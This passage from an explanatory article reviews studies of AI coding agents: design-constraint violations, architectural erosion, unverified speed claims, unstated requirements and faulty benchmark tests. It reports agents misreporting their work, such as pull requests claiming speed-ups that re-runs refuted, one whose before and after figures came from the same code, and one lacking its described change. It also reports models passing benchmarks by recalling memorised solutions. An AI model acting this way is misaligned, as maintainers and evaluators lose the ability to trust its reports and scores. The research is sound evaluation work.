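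Passing the tests was a poor guide to satisfying the design. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 53% of the patches that passed the tests met every applicable design constraint, compared with 48% of those that failed. Lingxi had the largest difference, 36% compared with 24%, and even that could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which never exceeded 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

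Part of this result follows from how the benchmark was built. It excludes constraints that only described bugs, which tests would be most likely to cover. Mistakes by the AI judges would also make any real relationship harder to detect. The result still shows that a high pass rate gives a project very little assurance about its design, but it doesn't show that skill at writing working code is unrelated to skill at design.

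The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. On SWE-bench Pro, where all four models ran in the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its rate of satisfying the design was only nine percentage points higher. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The four models broke 377 different constraints between them, and all four broke 35 of these. One constraint that agents repeatedly missed applied to a Django function that locks a file so that two programs can't change it at once. The function should catch only the error that means another program already holds the lock. The agent's patch caught every operating-system error, so a real failure could look like a locked file. A test that triggered a different error would have exposed the mistake. Patel and colleagues found in CodeThread that changes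 like this one to how code handles errors were the clearest warning that the next task would fail.

### Telling agents the constraints

If agents break constraints because they don't know them, giving agents the constraints should reduce violations. Yu and colleagues gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.9% to 35.3%, but every agent's violation rate stayed above 30%. GPT-5's test pass rate rose slightly, while the other agents' pass rates fell.

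That gain is small, even though the agents received the same constraints that the judges later used to grade them. One agent was told to reuse functions the project already had. It recognised them, but its patch still fell back on its own version in some situations. Not knowing the constraints therefore explains only some of the violations. Some of the rest may not be real violations, because the judges can wrongly mark a patch as breaking a constraint.

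### Whole projects after agents arrive

If agents break the design in four patches out of ten and nobody corrects them, faults should build up in real projects. Larsen and Moghaddam looked for them in 151 open-source Java projects. In 74 of these, configuration files or labels on changes showed that developers had started using a coding agent. The other 77 were similar projects with no sign of agent use. They compared how the two groups changed over the same period, from six months before adoption to six months after.

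They counted four architectural smells, which are patterns in how parts depend on each other that often cause trouble:

- a cycle, where parts depend on each other in a circle
- an unstable dependency, where a part relies on one that is more likely to change
- a hub, which many parts use and which itself uses many others
- a "god component", an oversized part that does too much

The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% in the projects that adopted agents, but only because the code grew. The number of smells barely changed (up 1.1%), while the number of lines grew by 12.8%. A project with 300 smells in 50,000 lines would end up with about 303 in 56,400, so its density would fall even though none of the original smells had gone away.

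The number of smells barely changed, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8% to a rise of 11%. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but the researchers tested four smells, so this rise could be due to chance. The analysis also ran out of memory and failed on some projects, particularly the largest ones. Under the most pessimistic assumption about these missing projects, density may not have fallen at all.

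This seems to conflict with the Cursor study by He, Miller and colleagues, in which complexity rose by about 40% after adoption. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each part while respecting the boundaries between parts. Nobody has tested this, but the two studies measure different things, and a long function with many branches adds complexity without creating a cycle.

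The Java study also can't detect most of what SWE-Shield measures. Neither version of the shop's program has cycles, hubs or god components, so a smell detector would not distinguish them. The researchers would have needed to know each team's intended architecture to find erosion in the full sense, and few open-source projects record that. The study covered established projects, whose structure people had already settled, and six months may be too short for poor decisions to matter.

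Some teams write down part of the intended architecture for their agents, such as a rule that web page code must not use database code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 7,480 changes against such rules. Of the changes with visible signs of an agent, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other changes. There were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

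These rates are far below SWE-Shield's 36–43%, but the studies measure different things. Most changes don't involve a rule about which parts of a system may use which others, while SWE-Shield selected constraints that were relevant to the issue. Agents in real projects may also have read the rules before they started, and people could correct their work before it was merged.

### Systems that agents design themselves

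An agent that starts a new system has no existing structure to follow, so it makes architectural decisions whether or not anyone asks it to. Konrad and colleagues call this "vibe architecting" in *Architecture Without Architects*. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) credits them with showing that rewording a prompt can change the structure of the system produced for the same task. Someone who rewords a request may therefore change the architecture without knowing it, and nobody reviews the result as an architectural decision.

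In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the same system three times from functional requirements alone and three times with a description of the intended architecture as well. Without the description, it met every functional requirement but did the work in request handlers that all used one shared data store. A judge gave it an average score of 5.08 without the description and 8.42 with it. The largest gains were in how closely it followed the architecture, which it couldn't have known without the description. With only three runs per condition, the experiment mainly shows that the agent can follow a design when given one.

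*Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (Slater, 2025), a pilot study, gives weak support for that. Three models had to build a small library-lending service in which the core logic was not allowed to import database code or other outside tools. The prompt also asked for faster performance, to encourage violations. GPT-5.1 never broke the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it once in a minor way, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B broke it in four runs out of five. With only five runs per model, a result of no violations is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 45%.

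Practitioners report similar problems. *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, found that vague prompts often produced code that worked locally but did not meet structural requirements, such as keeping each customer's data separate. Participants in a focus group reported in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) said that agents struggle when they start from an empty project.

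The most detailed account is from the developer Lalit Maganti, relayed by Willison (2026) in *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*. Maganti wanted tools to check and format queries for SQLite, a widely used database, but had put off building them for years because he would have to deal with more than 400 grammar rules. Claude Code helped him build a working prototype. The details worked, but the system had no coherent architecture, so he threw it away and started again. The second version took much longer, and he made many more of the decisions himself.

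Maganti's explanation is relevant to whether Parnas's advice still matters. Information hiding saves programmers the work of changing code in many places, but an agent can make those changes with little effort. Maganti kept postponing design decisions because the agent could always reorganise the code later. In the meantime the code stayed confusing, and he found it harder to think clearly about what he was building.

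This is one person's experience on one project, and developers threw away prototypes long before agents existed. The prototype was useful, because it got him started after eight years. But the shop's open design is still a problem even when edits take little effort. An agent that moves the subscriber list has to find every function that reads the old file, and if it misses one, the tests will reveal the mistake only if they cover that function.

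## Why can code that passes its tests be far too slow?

Slow code usually passes tests that check only results, as the pairwise version of `clean_list` does. A test can check speed too, but someone has to decide how much data to use and how slow is too slow. Agents seldom include such tests, even in changes made solely to improve speed. Researchers re-ran 30 of those changes that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

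### A database that reads every row

An extreme example is an AI-generated rewrite of SQLite, the database that Maganti's tools were for, in the programming language Rust. The rewrite had 576,000 lines and passed its own tests. In a benchmark published in a March 2026 blog post, it took 1,815 milliseconds to find 100 rows by primary key, the value that identifies a row, such as a customer number. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds, a reported ratio of 20,171.

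SQLite keeps an index, a tree sorted by key. To find customer 57, it compares 57 with a key near the middle, rules out the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Seven steps are enough for 100 rows, because 2⁷ is 128. But before a database runs a query, it has to check whether the query can use the index. The rewrite missed this check for primary keys, so it scanned the whole table on every lookup.

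On a table of 100 rows, 100 lookups need about 700 steps with the index and 10,000 comparisons without it, so the scan accounts for only a factor of 14 in the slowdown. The post attributes the remaining factor of roughly 1,400 to heavy work in each operation, so fixing the index check alone could leave the rewrite more than a thousand times slower than SQLite on this test.

The scan matters much more as the table grows:

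| Rows in the table | Steps per lookup with the index | Rows read without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 | 714 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

In the March timing, the rewrite took about 0.18 milliseconds per row. At that rate, one lookup in a table of a million rows would take three minutes. The real time may be shorter, because some of the 0.18 milliseconds is probably overhead that is the same for any table size. Timing the same lookups on 1,000 rows would help separate that overhead from the time that grows with the table.

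Tests can miss a performance cliff, a sharp loss of speed that appears only beyond some data size, load or pattern of use. A test that looks up one row gets the right row after about 18 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice. A web page that made 1,000 of these lookups would take about 18 seconds to load.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller change with a similar fault. OpenAI's Codex edited wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, to store a recording's frequency data so that zooming would not require calculating it again. The new code checks whether it has already processed the recording but never marks it as processed, so it repeats the calculation every time and draws the same picture as before. The project's owner merged the change four minutes after opening it.

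### Why timing is harder than it looks

A program's running time varies from run to run, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its code. In a study that Qi and colleagues review, Mytkowicz and colleagues (2009) found that an improvement could look like a slowdown because of the order in which a build tool joined the program's files or the size of the settings that the operating system passed to it. On rented cloud machines, Laaber and colleagues (2019) could detect a 10% slowdown only by running the old and new versions on the same machine in random order.

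Repeating the measurements reduces the noise but takes time. Laaber and Leitner (2018) found that the performance tests of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours. Few teams would wait that long after every change.

Even a crude timing comparison with the original would have exposed the fault in the SQLite rewrite, because measurement noise can hide a 10% slowdown but not a 20,000-fold one.

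A test can also avoid the noise by counting something instead of timing it, such as how many rows a query reads. The count should be the same on every run, but it may not show whether the slow task got faster. In GitButler, a tool for managing code changes, GitHub's Copilot tried to speed up the display of a list of branches by adding a cache (a store of earlier results) for the user's name and email address. Its test requested the name twice and confirmed that the program fetched it only once, but never displayed the list. The maintainer closed the pull request because the project's query system already had a cache.

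Choosing the workload matters as much as measuring the speed. An agent's change to the Java library java-util replaced a search that checked keys one by one with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range. The new search was 9% slower with four keys, the number used in the pull request's own test, but 4.8 times faster with 600. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how many keys the library's users have.

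Sometimes the measured gain is real but nobody benefits from it. Copilot changed a program called Thoth to load some large components only when it received its first INIT command, which reportedly cut the initial loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer rejected the change because "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to load the components a moment later.

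Someone also has to choose the time limit, and a cautious choice can make the test almost useless:

- In the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code needed only 0.041 milliseconds, so it could have become more than 2,000 times slower and still passed.
- In the booking tool Cal.com, the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Its test allowed two seconds. That would catch a return to the old code, but the new code could become 28 times slower without failing.

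Instead of setting a fixed time limit, a test could compare how long lookups take at two table sizes. When a table grows from 100 rows to 10,000, an indexed lookup takes twice as many steps, while a scan reads 100 times as many rows. The test could require the time to grow by less than a factor of ten, which leaves plenty of room for noise and works on both fast and slow machines. It would probably catch the missing index check, but it would miss much of the other heavy work in the SQLite rewrite because that work also slows down lookups in small tables.

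### Re-running the claims that projects rejected

Qi and colleagues searched the AIDev dataset for agent pull requests that aimed to make a program more efficient. They used a text filter and language models to narrow 71,677 pull requests to 1,613, then classified those by hand. This left 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 projects. The data runs up to October 2025.

Projects had merged 57% of the performance fixes they had decided on. Agents had changed tests in 37% of all the fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark (a standard task for measuring speed). Projects were no more likely to merge fixes that included one. How often a project had merged earlier agent work was a better predictor. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their previous agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% in projects that had merged more than 90%.

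To test the claims themselves, the researchers drew 30 rejected fixes that reported a measurement and managed to run 23 of them. An AI agent ran the same workload three times on the code before the fix and three times on the code after it. A claim held if the speed-up above 1 was at least half of what the pull request had claimed:

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

A fix with a claimed threefold speed-up had to make the program at least twice as fast. If the claim had no number, the fix had to make the program at least 1.2 times as fast.

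Only six of the 23 claims held, four fixes brought a smaller gain than claimed, and 13 failed. Of those 13, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change it described. A fix to the query engine Opteryx made one query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. Another, for an add-on to the 3D program Blender, made a benchmark 57 times slower. The "before" and "after" measurements in that fix's description came from the same version of the code.

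The sample contains only rejected fixes with a reported measurement, so these numbers don't show how often agents' speed claims are false in general. In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent running the experiment had to invent a workload, and some of the fixes might have helped on a different one. The results also don't show that maintainers rejected the fixes because the claims were false, since reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of all the rejections and gave no reason in 61%.

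### Re-running the fixes that projects merged

Qi and colleagues measured 30 merged fixes more carefully. For each fix, they alternated between the old and new code, running each version 12 times at each of three data sizes. They counted a fix as delivering a speedup if it was at least 5% faster at the largest size, the difference was statistically reliable, and the measurement was consistent with the pull request's claimed number, if it gave one.

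Eighteen fixes met this standard. Three made the program faster, but by less than claimed. The other nine failed, six because they gained less than 5% and three because they made the program slower. The results also varied with size. Eight fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 successful ones helped only at the larger sizes.

The tests included with the fixes would seldom have revealed the inefficiency in the old code. All 30 fixes changed at least one test file. The tests from 28 fixes could run on the old code, and those from 17 of the 28 passed. Only two fixes had tests that failed because the old code was inefficient.

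The merged and rejected results are not comparable, because the researchers chose the fixes differently and applied a stricter standard to the merged ones. The merged fixes also had to build and run without a network, database or user interface. This requirement favours small, self-contained changes, whose gains can easily disappear, so the failure rate of nine in 30 may be too high for merged fixes in general. But it also excludes database queries, where a fault like the missing index check could do the most harm.

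The researchers did not re-run any human fixes, so the experiment can't show that agents are worse than people at this. Human optimisations fail too. Selakovic and Pradel (2016) found that 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations slowed the program on at least one of the engines that run the language.

### Faster code that gives different answers

An optimisation should normally leave a program's results unchanged, so the old version can supply the expected outputs. Qi and colleagues used this to avoid part of the oracle problem. They generated tests that exercised the changed lines, ran them on the code before and after each merged fix, and compared the outputs.

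The outputs differed in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless. For example, one parser now raises an error where it used to hang. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. Ten of those 14 failed or gave a different result on inputs that the code was meant to handle.

The binary search in java-util could fail to find a key if the program had added its keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. Another fix changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, and the new version let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. A third fix changed how a program checks permissions, and the program could then refuse access that a user's parent role had granted.

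None of these inputs appeared in the pull requests' tests. But a tool found the differences by comparing the two versions, so automated checks can catch such problems. A reviewer can use the same method to check whether an optimisation is safe, without knowing anything about the workload.

### Agents and human developers

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. Both groups came from the same set of projects and were matched by week, from December 2024 to June 2026.

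| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median lines changed | 130.5 | 81 |
| Reported some evidence for the improvement | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those with evidence, relied mainly on benchmarks | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those with evidence, relied mainly on reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those with evidence, gave a performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The two groups made much the same kinds of optimisation. They differed most in the evidence they gave, with agents more often arguing from the code that a change should be faster instead of benchmarking it. That can be enough, for example when a change removes a repeated calculation. It works less well for a cache, which may use more memory or store something the program never needs again. The gap in benchmark use had closed by the end of the study.

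About half of the pull requests with evidence gave no performance figure, whether an agent or a person wrote them. This share is approximate because Peng and colleagues searched for figures using text patterns, which would miss numbers in screenshots. They also did not re-test any of the claims, so a pull request with a wrong number still counts as having evidence.

Qi and colleagues found measurements less often than Peng and colleagues did, in 15% of merged agent fixes and 20% of rejected ones. Qi's data ends about seven months earlier, and Peng's team found that both groups reported evidence more often over time. The two teams also used different definitions, so it isn't clear how much agents have improved.

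The lower merge rate is weak evidence that agents write worse optimisations. Qi and colleagues examined pull requests of all kinds in five projects where agents and people both contributed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests in each group. They also merged 61% of the unapproved human pull requests but only 12% of the agents', mostly because human authors could merge their own work. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the overall rates are 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

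In one of these projects, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in the prompts sent to a language model. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines and merged the change within 14 minutes.

### When someone has already chosen the workload

Optimisation benchmarks remove much of the uncertainty because their designers have already decided what to run. GSO and SWE-fficiency both take tasks from real projects, run the agent's patch in a fixed setup and compare its speed-up with that of an expert's. GSO reports how many tasks an agent solves, while SWE-fficiency reports the agent's speed-up relative to the expert's.

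Qi and colleagues report that when the GSO and SWE-fficiency benchmarks appeared in 2025, agents solved fewer than 5% of GSO's 102 tasks. On SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, agents' speed-ups were less than 0.23 times the expert's. At that ratio, if an expert made a program ten times as fast, an agent would make it at most about 2.3 times as fast. Agents have become much better at other programming tasks since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

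Agents also do better when they can measure their own work. Qi and colleagues cite an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2025) on 81 performance bugs in software for Microsoft's .NET platform. When the agent benchmarked its own fixes, its success rate rose from 3% to 20%. This suggests that a lack of feedback was part of the problem.

Willison describes a larger use of the same idea at the online-shop company Shopify. An agent received a script that ran the tests and reported benchmark scores for Liquid, the company's software for turning templates into web pages. It ran around 120 experiments, which produced 93 changes to the code. The tests checked that the output was still correct, and the agent used the scores to decide which ideas to keep. The scores reflect only the templates in the benchmark, so a shop with very different templates may gain less.

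## How can work meet every stated requirement and miss what was wanted?

In the Shopify experiment, someone had already turned the goal into tests and a score, but most requests give an agent much less information. When researchers remove information from a request, agents complete far fewer tasks. In two experiments, asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of that loss. But some wishes form only when the requester sees the result, so questions can't uncover them beforehand and nobody can write tests for them in advance.

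### Three kinds of unstated intent

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for a program that removes repeated addresses from the mailing list. The owner might also want the program to keep a copy of the original list in case something goes wrong, but think this too obvious to mention.

Other wishes are recorded only in the project's history. For example, an earlier version may have dropped every email address with a plus sign in it, until a customer complained and a programmer fixed the bug and left a note. The owner has forgotten this but would not want the bug back. The comments on Django's duplicate-options ticket were a real example of such a record.

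The third kind appears only once the owner sees the result. A day earlier, the owner would have said that every address should get a copy. Then the owner looks at the cleaned list, notices that one family gets three newsletters at three addresses, and decides that one per household would be better.

A test needs an expected result. For the first two kinds, the owner knows that result or the project's records contain it before the agent starts, so someone who asks the right question or searches the right place can write the test. For the third kind, the expected result doesn't exist at that point. A test written the day before would have required a newsletter for every address, and the program the owner now wants would fail it.

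*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The researchers judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. The other 48% had to come from the user, but the figures don't separate what users already knew from what they realised on seeing the work.

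### The disk-cleanup program

The March 2026 blog post that timed the SQLite rewrite also criticises an 82,000-line disk-cleanup program, on the grounds that a one-line scheduled command could replace it. Operating systems can run commands at fixed times, so one line is enough to set up, for example, a nightly deletion of every leftover file older than a week.

The critic argues that the program can do everything in its description and still be a poor answer, because people want a disk that doesn't fill up. Somebody has to maintain its 82,000 lines, and just reading them at 1,000 lines an hour would take about two working weeks. Mistakes also matter because the program deletes files. An experienced colleague might have asked at the start whether a scheduled command would be enough.

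A fixed rule about age may be too crude. A disk can fill up in an hour, long before the nightly command runs, and the command might delete an old file that another program still needs. A larger program can monitor free space and choose more carefully what to delete. Those features justify more than one line of code, but they don't seem to require 82,000.

The author's better reply is that the critic didn't request the program. The author may have wanted exactly this program, in which case the work didn't miss what was wanted, and the critic wants something else.

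A size check, such as a rule that rejects anything over 500 lines, would be easy to write. But someone would choose that limit only after realising that a small solution exists, and by then they could write the command instead.

### Hiding details from an agent

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, measured the cost of missing information on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They gave each agent the issues in three settings:

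- In the Full setting, the agent received the original issue and could not ask questions.
- In the Hidden setting, it received a short summary and could not ask questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to leave out the important details.
- In the Interaction setting, it received the summary and had to ask questions. A second model, which had the full issue, played the person who reported it.

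Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8% of the issues in the Interaction setting, where it could ask for missing details. This was 74% more than in the Hidden setting, where it solved roughly 15% without those details, and about 80% of its Full result, roughly 34% with every detail provided. Asking therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between its Hidden and Full scores. Two open models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1, reached only 59% and 54% of their Full results in the Interaction setting.

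Agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned doing so. The researchers also mixed complete issues with summarised ones and told the agents that asking about gaps was critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly whether to ask in 89% of cases. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the complete issues.

The better agents also asked better questions. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only for information they couldn't find there, while Deepseek-v2 wasted questions on technical details a user would not know. *ClarEval* (2026) partly blames poor questioning on benchmarks, which reward guessing because they grade agents only on pass rate. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which missing details most affect success and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to train models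 to ask questions.

This experiment probably overstates the usual loss, because real requests are seldom so vague on purpose. It may also overstate how much asking helps, since the simulated user had the full issue and always replied. Vijayvargiya and colleagues were surprised by how many summarised issues Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved without asking, and credited its programming skill. The model might also have remembered some of the fixes, which are public.

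### Clients who leave things out

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions of a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It then builds the software with no further contact. The agent succeeds at a task only if the software passes every test.

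Two of the models also did the tasks without asking anything, and with the full requirements from the start:

| Model | No questions | After asking | Full requirements | Share of the loss recovered by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models Li and colleagues tested, with 67% after asking. The scores of 5% and 6% probably exaggerate how badly an agent guesses a client's wishes, because the tests also depend on details such as how to start the program and its output format. An agent that gets one of these details wrong fails even if the client would have liked the software.

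*SWE-Clar* offers little evidence about requirements that clients discover only when they see the result. Its simulated client has the complete requirements from the start, and the study excludes design work that tests could not judge objectively. In the real conversations where clients revealed requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came in the first quarter of the conversation and 31% came later. Some of the later ones may have been reactions to finished work, but the records don't show when the freelancers began to build.

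### Requirements the user doesn't know about

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark around users who lack some of the relevant facts. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a feature that retries the payment. The records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. A simple retry would charge those customers twice.

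This requirement belongs with the second kind of unstated intent, though it resembles the third because the user would discover it only after customers complained. The evidence was in the records beforehand, so the researchers could write the test in advance and a careful agent could avoid the mistake.

The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The partial instruction covers two of the five at most, and on average about 0.7, or 14%. After a failed attempt, the simulated user reports a consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent tries again. These are the success rates for four of the eight strongest models:

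| Model | Full instruction, one attempt | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |

An attempt counts as a success only if it meets all five requirements, so the success rate doesn't show how much the agents worked out. On the first attempt, the eight models met 42% to 69% of the individual requirements. Some of that was luck or ordinary good practice, because the same models met 26% to 50% when the researchers told them to follow the instruction literally. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project added 16 to 34 percentage points.

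Many of the failures came from misusing information the agent had access to. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it replayed past records that showed the fault but never fixed it. Complaints from the user often didn't help. Of the requirements the user complained about, 40% were still unmet two attempts later. The most common mistake was to fix only the order mentioned in the complaint and leave the faulty rule in place.

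Every task had a deliberate gap between what the user asked for and what the project needed, but 44% of the real sessions had no such gap in the first instruction. The drop of 53 to 67 points therefore applies to requests with something important missing, and would be smaller for the average request.

### What experienced developers know and don't write down

Knowledge of a project's history may also affect how much time AI saves. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

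METR named implicit knowledge of the project as one likely cause of the slowdown. Developers reported that the AI lacked context they had, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew more about. A developer might know that an odd-looking check protects users of an old version. If they don't think to mention it, the AI may remove the check, and they have to put it back. But the trial didn't isolate this cause from others, such as the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. It also measured time rather than missed requirements.

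The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true saving is likely to be larger. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks that developers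 had expected AI to shorten substantially.

None of this shows whether implicit knowledge matters less than it did. Newer agents may find more of it in the code, or developers may have learned to write more of it down. Developers may also still be correcting the same omissions but saving more time elsewhere.

### Tests that demand what nobody asked for

Tests can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting work that does what was requested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

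They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One such task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. OpenAI had engineers screen out tasks with such faults when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but they evidently missed some.

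In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the task didn't describe. In one from the mathematics library sympy, the human developer had fixed three issues at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

In July 2026, the company published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups then reviewed those. The two audits have different denominators:

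| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% and 34% |

The 59% applies only to the tasks reviewed, because the reviewers chose those most likely to have problems. At least 16% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks in this audit. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's models are scored on these tests, so the company has an interest in how people read the scores, but anyone can check the pylint and sympy examples.

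A faulty test doesn't always reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed a few failed patches and found hardly any valid work among them, though a patch can be wrong even when the test it failed is too strict.

Engineers found that in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the main fault was tests that covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

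Memory may explain some of these passes. In SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of Django. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' recorded changes.

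A person who wanted better diagrams from pylint would not care what the new function is called, so failing a test that depends on the name is no evidence that an agent missed what someone wanted. Passing it may only mean that the agent has seen the answer. The SWE-bench Pro reviewers counted a gap in a description as a fault only if the agent had to guess, not if it could fill the gap by reading nearby code.

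### How far a fuller specification can go

Experiments strongly support writing better requests as a remedy. Full requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna from 6% to 75% in *SWE-Clar*, and every strong model did far better with the full instruction in TiGanEval. But "full" there means about five requirements per task that the researchers had worked out beforehand, and a requester at the start of a project has no such list.

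It is also impractical for the requester to write everything down, because a specification that settled every choice would need about as much information as the program, in language nearly as precise as code. Ten independent yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 different programs, and it takes ten answers to pick out one. Even for `clean_list`, the requester would have to specify how to handle capital letters, spaces and blank entries, how to order the results, and which spelling to keep. Specifying all of this in English would take roughly as many lines as the lookup version.

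Most requests don't need to specify every choice, because the requester doesn't care about most of them. "Sort these addresses alphabetically" is shorter than a sorting program because it leaves the method open. A request only has to specify the choices that matter to the requester and that the agent would otherwise get wrong.

It is hard to know which choices a request should spell out. Suppose 100 choices matter and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It will make about five mistakes, and it will get all 100 right less than 1% of the time. Five more sentences in the request would have prevented the mistakes, but nobody knows beforehand which five. If the agent gets each choice right 99% of the time, it gets all 100 right about 37% of the time. Reading the codebase makes the agent more accurate, and asking good questions helps find the choices that the code doesn't settle.

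Having the agent write its own plan first is a less reliable fix. Liu and colleagues tried this with three models on the partial instructions, and none completed more tasks. Two met fewer requirements than they had without a plan, and Kimi K3's share fell from 69% to 55%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan with the same gaps as the request.

Requesters sometimes realize what they want only when they see the result. In TiGanEval, all eight strong models completed more tasks after the user had seen what went wrong, but in a real shop, customers could be charged twice before anyone saw the problem. It is safer to show the requester the result before it can do harm. The owner of the mailing list could look through the cleaned list before the program sends anything, and would probably notice the family due to receive three newsletters.

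## How many of these qualities can be turned into rules and tests?

Once the shop's owner has noticed three newsletters going to one family, a programmer can write a test to prevent it from happening again. Much of the gap between passing the tests and doing good work can be closed this way. But teams can turn only some of what reviewers ask for into tests. Researchers who tried this with 1,313 human review comments got working tests for 37%, and most of the tests they finally kept inspected the text of the code instead of running it.

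### The case that this is unfinished engineering

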